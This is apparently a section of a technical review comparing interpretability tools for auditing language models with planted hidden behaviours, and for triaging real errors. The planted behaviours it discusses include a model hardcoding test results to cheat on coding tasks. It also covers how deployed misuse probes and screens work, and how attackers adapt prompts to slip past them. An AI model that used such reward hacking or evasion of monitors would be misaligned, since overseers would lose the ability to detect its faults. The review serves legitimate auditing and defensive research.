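Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents, then given the weaker training against confession, the tools' average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On models trained on conversations, with the same training against confession, the tools' average was within a point of chat. On KTO-trained models, the internal tools lowered success by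 3.5 to 3.8 points.

Even where internal tools helped most, scaffolded text completion did far better, at 86.6%. This method has the model continue raw text, which suits a model trained on documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

Individual cases show why the averages vary. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with sparse-autoencoder features, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. Another model favoured Anthropic researchers, and no internal tool helped the agent find this. Scaffolded user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The three tools that read activations used 50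 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour.

Agents often failed to reach a correct conclusion even when a tool gave them good evidence, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". Agents never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents given Petri transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many pursued Petri's suggestions instead. One target model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. For this model, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agents saw these features but asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A tool can therefore do well when researchers judge its output directly but help little in an audit.

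### Activation oracles

The activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations, was among the best internal tools in AuditBench. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and give it a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?". Each question mark holds a place for one recorded activation vector. If h is the oracle's own activation at that position, in an early layer, and v is the recorded vector, the oracle continues with

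h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). The formula keeps only v's direction, (0, 1), and gives h′ = (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives no information about how large the recorded activation was.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations. It took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for one with 70 billion. The researchers trained each oracle on the original model, then used it on fine-tuned versions with secrets that were not in its training data.

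In a test on 20 models whose outputs hint at a secret word but never include it, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind, but a prompting method scored higher than both. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

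An oracle always gives a fluent answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, where accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence gave no useful signal. In one pair of examples, the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but when the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question, 75% of the samples agreed on the right answer and 10% on the wrong one. Agreement between samples was the best calibrated measure when the oracle answered freely. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each word directly was more accurate on every oracle, but auditors looking for an unknown fault seldom have such a list.

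Accuracy also depended on which layer the activations came from. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. The halfway setting works for Qwen3-8B, so an auditor who reused it for Qwen3.6-27B would have greatly underestimated the tool.

### Whether the oracle reads the activations

An oracle might produce a correct description by recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that, or by drawing on its own knowledge. A correct description therefore need not reflect anything the target model has computed. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two forerunners of activation oracles. The models had to give facts about something named in the input, such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1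 8B averaged 64% on six kinds of fact when given only the text, the same as a version trained to read activations. For a Ministral model, the average was 68% with text alone and 61% with activations. When the describing model had knowledge that the target lacked, it often attributed that knowledge to the target.

This objection does not apply to the secret-word results, because the word appears nowhere in the input. They show that an oracle can extract something the target learned in training. However, an auditor could also question the target directly, which worked better in AuditBench when an auxiliary model wrote the prompts.

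Results on subtler internal states are weaker. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a judge model classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic. One experiment compared identical phrases, such as "No, because it's a", from a model's reasoning about a complete problem and about one with information missing. The model's internal state should have differed between the two, but the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information. In another experiment, the oracle detected answers biased by the user's stated preference with an AUROC of 0.60, while a probe reached 0.77, though on its training data. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, adds that the oracles confidently hallucinate when pressed to be specific.

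In the same tests, when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

More training has not solved the problem so far. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways, which made the oracles much easier to use but only marginally more capable. Specialised training can even backfire. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that oracles fine-tuned on a concept can fail to name it in a target's activations, usually with high confidence, even though a linear decoder can still find the concept inside the oracle.

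Anthropic notes in its account of the method that an oracle may also infer something the target did not. The target's activations might encode several clues that a user is Irish without encoding that conclusion, and the oracle might infer it from the clues. Answering one question also takes more computation than producing the activation did. A probe for a property known in advance takes less computation and is easier to check.

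### Pando and the value of prompting

Researchers need to control how much they can learn from talking to a model if they want to measure what access to its internals adds. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields that include price, colour and miles per gallon. The decision follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, a third were trained to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

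The investigator received ten of the model's decisions and the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new cases. Chance accuracy is about 50%.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
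| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, only the two gradient-based methods gave a reliable advantage. Relevance patching here scored each input field by its influence on the decision, rather than producing a circuit. These scores help locate the cause in the input but not inside the model.

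A program with no access to the model's internals scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions by generating decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combining their predictions by vote. Knowing that the rule was a decision tree therefore helped about as much as having plain gradients, but someone auditing a real model does not know the form of the rule.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. For an ideal predictor,

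gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information (in nats) that the tool's output provides about the model's decision on a new case, beyond what the ten examples, the explanation and the case itself provide. If I is 0.02, no investigator can gain more than 10 percentage points. An ideal predictor would never do worse with a tool, because it could ignore it. Real agents sometimes did, as with the circuit tracer in two of the three conditions, though those differences were within the margin of error.

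To see why gradients helped, the researchers compared each tool's scores for the fields. Whether a field was in the hidden rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2% in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores mostly depended on which field was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it. This is the same distinction between readable and used information, tested here against a known rule.

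The gradient-based methods were better at finding the right fields than at recovering the full rule. For rules with four fields, relevance patching raised the score for naming the fields from 34.0 to 56.7 out of 100, but raised accuracy on new cases only from 57.2% to 60.8%. To predict new cases, the agent also needed the thresholds, such as the price above which the model answers no, and ten examples give little information about them.

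The circuit tracer's poor result is weak evidence against circuit tracing. Its output was so long that the researchers filtered and cut it to about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.1 had to interpret what was left. The transcoders dated from 2024, before anyone had planted these rules, so they may have had no suitable features. The agent also could not intervene on the model to test hypotheses drawn from the graph. The experiment therefore tested whether a long attribution graph helps an agent predict decisions, which is a narrower question than whether the graph is accurate.

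### Dependence on how the behaviour was planted

AuditBench's results varied with the type of training, but some of its models may also have shown their behaviour more often than others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often.

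The tools still did much better on some models than on others. An activation oracle and the investigating model that interpreted its answers identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then distilled the first models, training new ones on their outputs. The success rate on these distilled models was 16.3%, and only 5.6% when the first model had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). One possible reason is that the usual training texts have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the activations, which a distilled model may not pick up because it learns from another model's ordinary replies.

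Building the quirk into the model's original preference training, instead of adding it afterwards, also tended to make it harder to find. But the ranking of the training methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, a common way to make planted behaviours more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Changing the order of the training data had little effect on the cake models, which suggests that the differences between methods were not just noise.

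Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, asked whether planting a behaviour damages the model in other ways. The chat quality of 80 Pando models with no training in explanation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. Retraining all 80 with DPO to follow the same rules just as accurately undid much of this damage. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Changes in four measures of model quality explained 25% of the variation in this improvement, beyond the effect of the rule's complexity. A similar link for the circuit tracer depended too much on individual models to be reliable.

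Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern for the logit lens in 19 models from Szablewski's suite. The lens tended to work better on models with more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The pattern did not hold when they planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in medical models. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy tended to have more bias-related words in their Jacobian lens output (correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality tended to have fewer (−0.40). These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that the damage itself changes what the tools find.

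Results from the distilled models suggest that ordinary planted tests overstate how well tools work, while results from the retrained Pando models suggest that testing on a damaged model can make the logit lens look worse than it is. A tool's performance on a single planted model is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well it will work elsewhere.

Results also vary between runs of the investigating agent. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching agent five times on the same model, whose rule used three fields. The agent proposed a different rule almost every time, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. Pando averages over 240 models per condition, which removes much of this variation, but someone auditing one model should run the agent several times.

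### From planted to natural faults

Because researchers know what behaviour was planted, they can compare tools fairly on the same models. These tests can also show that a tool reveals information that a model has but does not output. They are less informative about how often the tool would succeed on a fault that nobody planted. A planted behaviour usually comes from a short round of training on narrow data, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops over a full training run. Many natural errors also come from a missing ability or an unreliable step, so there may be no hidden rule to find.

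Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in Pando's simple setting are unlikely to work on harder, real cases. This is plausible when a tool fails across many ways of planting the behaviour. Given the retraining results, failure on only one set of models is weaker evidence that a tool will fail on real cases.

The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model counted in them had a planted behaviour. Suppose 10 of 1,000 checkpoints have a hidden fault, and a tool flags half of the faulty ones and 5% of the healthy ones. It would flag 5 faulty checkpoints and about 50 healthy ones, so only about one warning in eleven would be correct. To use such a tool for triage, a developer would need to know its results on healthy models, including how often an investigator reports a behaviour that isn't there.

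The tools in Szablewski's study generally worked better on the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's than on the altered model's activations alone. Outside auditors often don't have the original model. A developer checking a new checkpoint usually has the previous one, so the results that rely on comparison are more relevant to developers doing such checks.

None of these benchmarks required the investigator to find the responsible components or repair the model. An agent in AuditBench could succeed by naming the behaviour after an ordinary conversation, without knowing which layer produced it.

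## Sorting real errors: what each approach can do and what it costs

A developer with a long list of real errors can't examine all of them closely. Computing time, memory, access to the model and people's time limit how many they can examine and which methods they can use.

### Computing time for 1,000 prompts

Qwen3 4B has 1,188 components and 350,208 MLP neurons, the largest counts among the five models that Li and Subramani studied. Activation patching takes one forward pass per prompt for each component or neuron patched. On 1,000 prompts, patching every component separately takes 1.19 million passes, and patching every neuron separately takes about 350 million. Gradient methods need a few passes per prompt, and a spectral measurement needs one.

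We can turn these counts into rough times. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 50-token prompt takes about 4 × 10¹¹ operations in a 4-billion-parameter model. A backward pass takes about twice as many. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at half its theoretical speed, the efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assume in their estimates.

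| Method | Passes for 1,000 prompts | Estimated time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral measurement | 1,000 forward | 1 second |
| Relevance patching | 2,000 forward, 1,000 backward | 3 seconds |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 7,000 forward, 5,000 backward | 14 seconds |
| Patching each component | 1.19 million forward | 16 minutes |
| Patching each neuron | 350 million forward | 78 hours |
| Patching each pair of components | 705 million forward | 157 hours |

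Real runs take longer because short prompts seldom keep a GPU that busy, but the ratios are still useful for comparing the methods. Patching every component of a small model is practical. Patching every neuron is possible but wasteful when a gradient method can produce a shortlist in seconds. Patching pairs can reveal components that back each other up, which single patches can miss, but testing every pair of neurons would take more than 1,500 years. Larger models have more parts and each pass takes longer, so the time needed for exhaustive patching grows faster than model size.

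### Transcoders, memory and people's time

Attribution graphs require a lot of compute up front to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 H100 hours, with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours.

The transcoders are also much larger than the models they imitate. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so these estimates imply roughly 63 billion parameters for the smaller transcoder and 380 billion for the larger. Most of these parameters are in output vectors, because each feature has a separate vector for every layer it can contribute to. At two bytes per parameter, even the smaller transcoder needs about 126 GB, more than one 80 GB H100 can hold.

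A developer trains a transcoder once per model and can then use it to trace many prompts. Researchers who study popular open models may be able to use a published transcoder. But a developer comparing training checkpoints may need to train a new one for each checkpoint, or use an old one that may lack features for whatever has changed.

Each graph then takes GPU time to produce and a person's time to read. In a study of agent memory, described below, one graph took about four minutes of GPU time for an 8-billion-parameter model with ready-made transcoders. At that rate, 1,000 errors would take 67 GPU-hours. Reading the graphs would take longer. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and takes considerable time and effort to understand. If a person needed an hour for each graph, 1,000 graphs would take 25 working weeks.

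Probes require less reading than circuit tracing but more labelling. In a clinical study discussed below, three physicians labelled each of 400 cases. Spectral measurements require no labels or graphs, but someone still has to find out what a change in a measurement means.

Storage depends on how much the developer records. Qwen3 4B has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions. At two bytes per number, the residual stream activations for 50,000 tokens take up about 0.26 GB for one layer and 9.2 GB for all layers, while the activations of all MLP neurons take up about 35 GB. Gradient methods need extra GPU memory to store intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. Even probes can be expensive to train on long inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that this cost over ten times as much as training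 on short inputs, for similar results, because of limits on moving data through memory.

Limited access to the model can also rule out some methods. Saved activations are enough for spectral measurements and probes, but not for patching, gradients or attribution graphs.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's memory

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies mem0, an open-source system that lets AI agents keep notes from one conversation to the next. Mem0 calls a language model in three steps. In the write step, the model extracts facts from a conversation. In the manage step, it compares each new fact with stored ones and decides whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. In the read step, it answers a question using up to five retrieved facts. An error in any step can lead to a fluent wrong answer. In one example, a small model overwrote a fact about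 a user's car with an unrelated hiking preference.

The method is meant to identify the faulty step from the model's internals. It uses three banks of 30 features, one bank per step, chosen from the features that recur in attribution graphs of correct runs of that step. To diagnose an error, it runs the final read prompt once normally and once with each bank set to zero. The bank whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer indicates the faulty step. For example, if that probability is 0.80 normally, 0.70 without the write bank, 0.35 without the manage bank and 0.60 without the read bank, the diagnosis would be a manage error.

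Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from a memory benchmark, LongMemEval, and clearly failed on 193. Of these failures, 76 came from the write step, 38 from the manage step and 79 from the read step.

| Method | Trained on labelled failures | Correct step named |
|---|---|---|
| Feature banks | No | 76.2% |
| Another language model reading the full record | No | 73.1% |
| Probe on hidden states | Yes | 67.4% |
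| Classifier using data from the three steps | Yes | 63.4% |
| Uncertainty of the outputs | No | 51.5% |
| Rules based on the answer's text | No | 45.4% |

The paper also gives 51.0% for always naming the most common step, but its own counts give 79 out of 193, or 40.9%.

The lead over the language model that read the record is six failures, which could easily be chance. That model needed no transcoder and no access to the weights, so a developer would probably try it first. The lead over the probe is 17 failures, which is better evidence, though a probe might do better with more labelled examples. The labels are imperfect, since a language model helped to assign them and it agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample.

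It is also unclear why the feature banks work as well as they do. A write error happens in an earlier call to the model, but the test changes features only in the read step. The test therefore can't measure the faulty computation directly, and depends on a correlation between the type of error and the features that matter for the final answer. That correlation held up fairly well on two other memory benchmarks, where the same banks scored 68.3% and 72.5%. On LongMemEval, banks built for the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 57.1%.

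Anyone who knows the right answer can identify write errors more simply by searching the stored memories for the missing fact. The researchers labelled write errors by checking whether the fact had ever entered the store. The feature banks are more useful when a user reports a wrong answer but nobody knows the right one.

Most of the computation happens before the first diagnosis. Tracing a few hundred correct runs took about 13 GPU-hours for each step of each model. The resulting test diagnoses each later error in four short passes.

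The traced features were much less useful for repair. Mao and colleagues multiplied the write and read features by five while the whole system ran. The share of facts recalled rose from 90.0% to 93.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model but fell from 83.8% to 21.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. Only the 8-billion-parameter model improved consistently, so they recommend using the features for diagnosis rather than steering.

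### Errors that a probe can detect but steering cannot fix

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested repair on a medical task. The models had to recognise whether a short case or patient message described a hazard that needed action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Physicians labelled 144 of the 400 cases as hazards.

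Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The reported 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions means little, because it subtracts the share of hazards detected from AUROC, which is a different measure.

The gap also depends on how the researchers scored the replies. Their program searched for keywords and could miss advice phrased in the third person, such as telling staff to contact the patient's doctor. A refined version raised the model's measured detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%. The mix of cases may also have helped the probe. Hazards made up 132 of the 200 written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages, so a detector that only distinguished written cases from real messages would get an AUROC of 0.83.

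The researchers then tried four approaches to correcting the missed hazards while the model ran. One was tested on Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The study's "activation patching" adds a direction to the activations, so it is closer to steering than to the patching described earlier.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
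|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: "activation patching", strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: "activation patching", strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer along a truthfulness direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
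| Qwen: steer along a truthfulness direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer along a random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the written cases. Intervening on the concepts worked no better than intervening on random ones. Steering along a truthfulness direction at strength 10 gave the best result, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers computed this direction from the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards. They ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at the same strength. At strength 5, the random direction did more harm than good, while the truthfulness direction gave a net gain of ten hazards.

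This comparison counts only hazards. Steering a model to flag more messages would correct missed hazards and keep its correct detections, but it might also cause false alarms on benign messages. The net gain of 15 hazards is therefore not enough to establish that overall accuracy improved.

The sparse-autoencoder result is weak evidence against learned features. The researchers trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, compared with 88 in the 10-million-feature transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained. None of the four approaches traced a circuit for an individual error, so we don't know whether a better diagnosis would have led to a better repair.

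The study does support Basu and colleagues' suggestion that a probe could flag cases for a person to review, without trying to change the model's answer. The developer would still have to confirm that the probe works on real messages alone, where only 6% of cases were hazards.

### Choosing attention heads for closer study

A method that takes little compute could also narrow down where to look inside the model. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tried this on StarCoder2, a family of code models, in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They treated each head's table of attention weights between tokens as an image and trained a small vision model to fill in missing parts of these images. Training took less than 100 GPU-hours. They then used the vision model to group similar patterns.

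A classifier then used each head's pattern group to predict whether the model had completed a piece of Java code correctly. Half the examples were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between 55% and about 70%, depending on the task. That is too low to detect errors reliably, but only a few heads accounted for most of its predictions, which made them the candidates for closer study.

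The researchers tested the candidates by switching heads off. In the 15-billion-parameter model, switching off a few heads improved predictions of where a line of code should end. Across 1,000 predictions that had been wrong and 1,000 that had been right, the net gain was 271 correct predictions, or 13.6%.

The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where wrong predictions are rarer. Suppose the change fixed 300 of the 1,000 wrong predictions and spoiled 29 of the 1,000 right ones. If the model is normally right 90% of the time, in 1,000 ordinary predictions the change would fix 30 of the 100 wrong ones and spoil 26 of the 900 right ones, a net gain of four correct predictions.

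Removing heads associated with wrong predictions raised accuracy, but so did removing heads associated with right ones. The ranking therefore helps find heads that affect the answer, but it doesn't show whether a head helps or harms. Removing too many heads left the model with no correct predictions. Katzy and colleagues leave the detailed tracing of these heads to future work, so nobody has yet measured how much tracing effort the shortlist saves.

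### Probes in deployed systems

Developers already use activation probes at scale, mainly to detect misuse by people. Google DeepMind has deployed them in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind these probes, which focused on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro at classifying requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

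They also combined a probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. The language model classifies only the requests in between. In one setting, these were 8% of all requests, and the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

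Long inputs caused problems for the probes because many of them average their scores over all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose 100 tokens score 5 each and 9,900 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is −0.94, which looks safe, although the highest score is 5. Probes designed to fix this use the highest score for a token or a short window. They handled long inputs better, but none of the techniques did much to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

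Anthropic developed a similar system because its earlier filters used too much compute. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7% to compute costs. In its successor, a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that the probe can flag more traffic because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system wrongly flags 0.05% of production traffic.

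*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that can detect harm while a model is still writing. The team built it at Reflection AI for Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model, but the probe has only about 350,000 parameters. It updates a running summary of the conversation at each token, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one.

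The researchers divided long agent sessions into requests, actions and explanations, and had a language model label each part. Trained on over a million labelled parts, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful parts in new sessions, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra GPU, the probe slowed output by 0.6%.

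All these probes were trained on many examples to detect a known kind of harm. Their results are strong evidence that probes can screen heavy traffic with little compute, but weaker evidence that a probe could find an unfamiliar fault in a new checkpoint.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that simple tools such as activation steering can reveal behaviour that elaborate methods miss. As evidence, it cites interpretability work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being evaluated.

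### Practical results or full understanding

The same review broadly supports a change of direction at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for the real aim and have checkable results. They start with simple methods such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

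Critics object that people may get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the aim behind it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* raises this as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on improving a metric will crowd out work on understanding. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, seldom start from a practical plan.

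The safety case for deeper understanding is that a model might behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. Barez and colleagues argue that standard safety training and adversarial testing are not robust to a model that deceives its developers. A complete account of the model's mechanism could, in principle, reveal the deception even if the model passed every test. Ameisen and colleagues describe the long-term goal as a set of interpretable units and connections that are valid on every input. They acknowledge that an attribution graph falls short of this goal because the graph is valid only for the prompt it came from.

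Current evidence favours trying simple methods first when sorting errors. A language model reading the record came within six failures of the feature banks, and in AuditBench varied prompting did better than tools that used the model's internals. But simple methods work only where someone can check the result. They give little guidance on faults that nobody has thought to test for, the faults that most concern advocates of full understanding.

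### What happens when the screen misses a fault

A common compromise is to screen everything with a method that takes little compute, then trace only the flagged cases. Katzy and colleagues propose their method for this purpose, and the misuse monitors already work similarly, although the monitors' second stage is another classifier. The weakness is that faults missed by the first stage never reach the second.

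Suppose 100 runs in a million are faulty, and a screen flags 55,000 runs, including 90 of the faulty ones. The second stage can then find at most 90 faults. Tracing every flagged run is impractical because 55,000 attribution graphs at four minutes each would take about 3,700 GPU-hours and far more reading than any team could do. The developer needs another fast screen before tracing, and that screen may miss faults as well.

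Lowering the screen's threshold catches more faults but sends more healthy runs to the next stage. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs helps only if the missed faults are common. If a fault affects 1% of the unflagged runs, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected run. In the example above, ten faults remain among 945,000 unflagged runs, so even a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

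Misses are also systematic. An alarm set to go off when rank falls would have missed every run that Wang damaged with eight repeated examples, because rank rose in those runs. A probe trained on one kind of error may miss another completely, and people who misuse a model will look for prompts that the screen accepts. A second screen adds nothing if it misses the same cases as the first, but if two screens each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% get past both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that combining probes with a separate classifier improved detection.

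Tracing and screening can reveal an unknown fault only if the model is run on inputs that trigger it. Developers can screen many more inputs than they can trace, so tracing is not a better way to search for unknown faults, even though screening is weak.

A developer can also trace first and screen later, as Mao and colleagues did when they turned graphs of correct runs into a test that takes little compute. Such a test can detect faults that an existing screen misses, but only in behaviours someone has already traced.

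The table compares the two approaches on the four triage tasks. The last column gives a simpler option to try first.

| Task | Activation-only diagnostics | Circuit tracing and other interventions | Simpler option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | Probes work well for known faults with many labelled examples. Spectral alarms during training have not beaten held-out loss. | Too expensive to run on every input. Useful mainly for building cheaper tests. | Held-out loss, varied prompts or another model reading the output |
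| Locate it | Can suggest a layer or a token, but the model may not use the information there. | Can identify components, neurons or features that affect the output, though repeated searches may give different lists. | Logs of each step in a system such as an agent's memory |
| Explain it | Can suggest hypotheses, but cannot establish a cause. | Can support an account of the steps behind a narrow behaviour. Attention is often the missing part. | Controlled changes to the prompt, which can find the cause in the input but not the mechanism |
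| Guide a repair | Can provide a direction for steering. In the clinical study, the best one corrected 24% of missed hazards. | Can provide targets to change. Amplifying memory features helped consistently in one of four models. | Sending flagged cases to a person |

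## Comparisons across model architectures

Most of the evidence in this table comes from transformers that generate text one token at a time. A developer with another kind of model has to check separately whether a method runs on it and whether findings from other models hold for it, because the two answers often differ.

### What a replication would have to show

With circuits, it is not even obvious what would count as the same finding in two models. The heads within a layer have no natural order, so the first head in layer 3 of one model has no special connection to the first head in layer 3 of another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which a finding might carry over:

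- *Function.* Parts of both models do the same job.
- *Position.* The parts sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Development.* They appear at a similar point in training.
- *Relations.* They connect to other parts in the same way, as induction heads do to previous-token heads.
- *Configuration.* They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers only shared function strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same. Agreement in the other respects makes it more plausible that they are the same, and helps a researcher decide where or when to look in a new model.

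Trott tried the scheme on heads that attend mainly to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and nine random seeds for each size. In every size these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation. The layer where they formed was less consistent. In the smallest model it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, although the architecture and training data were the same.

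The experiment measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so it doesn't establish that heads in the two models share a function. Establishing that would require intervening in each model on a task both can do.

Trott argues that even if developers could automatically trace each new model from scratch, researchers could not make sense of the results without knowing which differences between models matter. Tracing from scratch can also take a lot of compute, since a transcoder can require thousands of GPU-hours. But the available models are a poor sample to generalise from, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. Similar results across five popular models may partly reflect shared design habits.

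### Which steps of tracing each architecture affects

In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one key-value head to save memory, so ablating a key-value head disables every query head in the group.

*Mixture-of-experts models* complicate patching because a patch in one layer may change which experts the router picks in later layers. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the new routing. Running the patch twice, once with the router free and once with its original choices held fixed, could separate them. If the effects were 0.8 and 0.5, the change in routing would account for the difference of 0.3. Gradient estimates would omit this difference because they treat the choice of experts as fixed.

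The search also gets larger because some models have 256 or more experts in a layer. A layer that uses 8 of 256 experts for each token has about 400 trillion possible selections. The mixture-of-experts results described earlier concern how many neurons a model needs, so they don't show whether a circuit found in an ordinary transformer recurs in a mixture-of-experts model.

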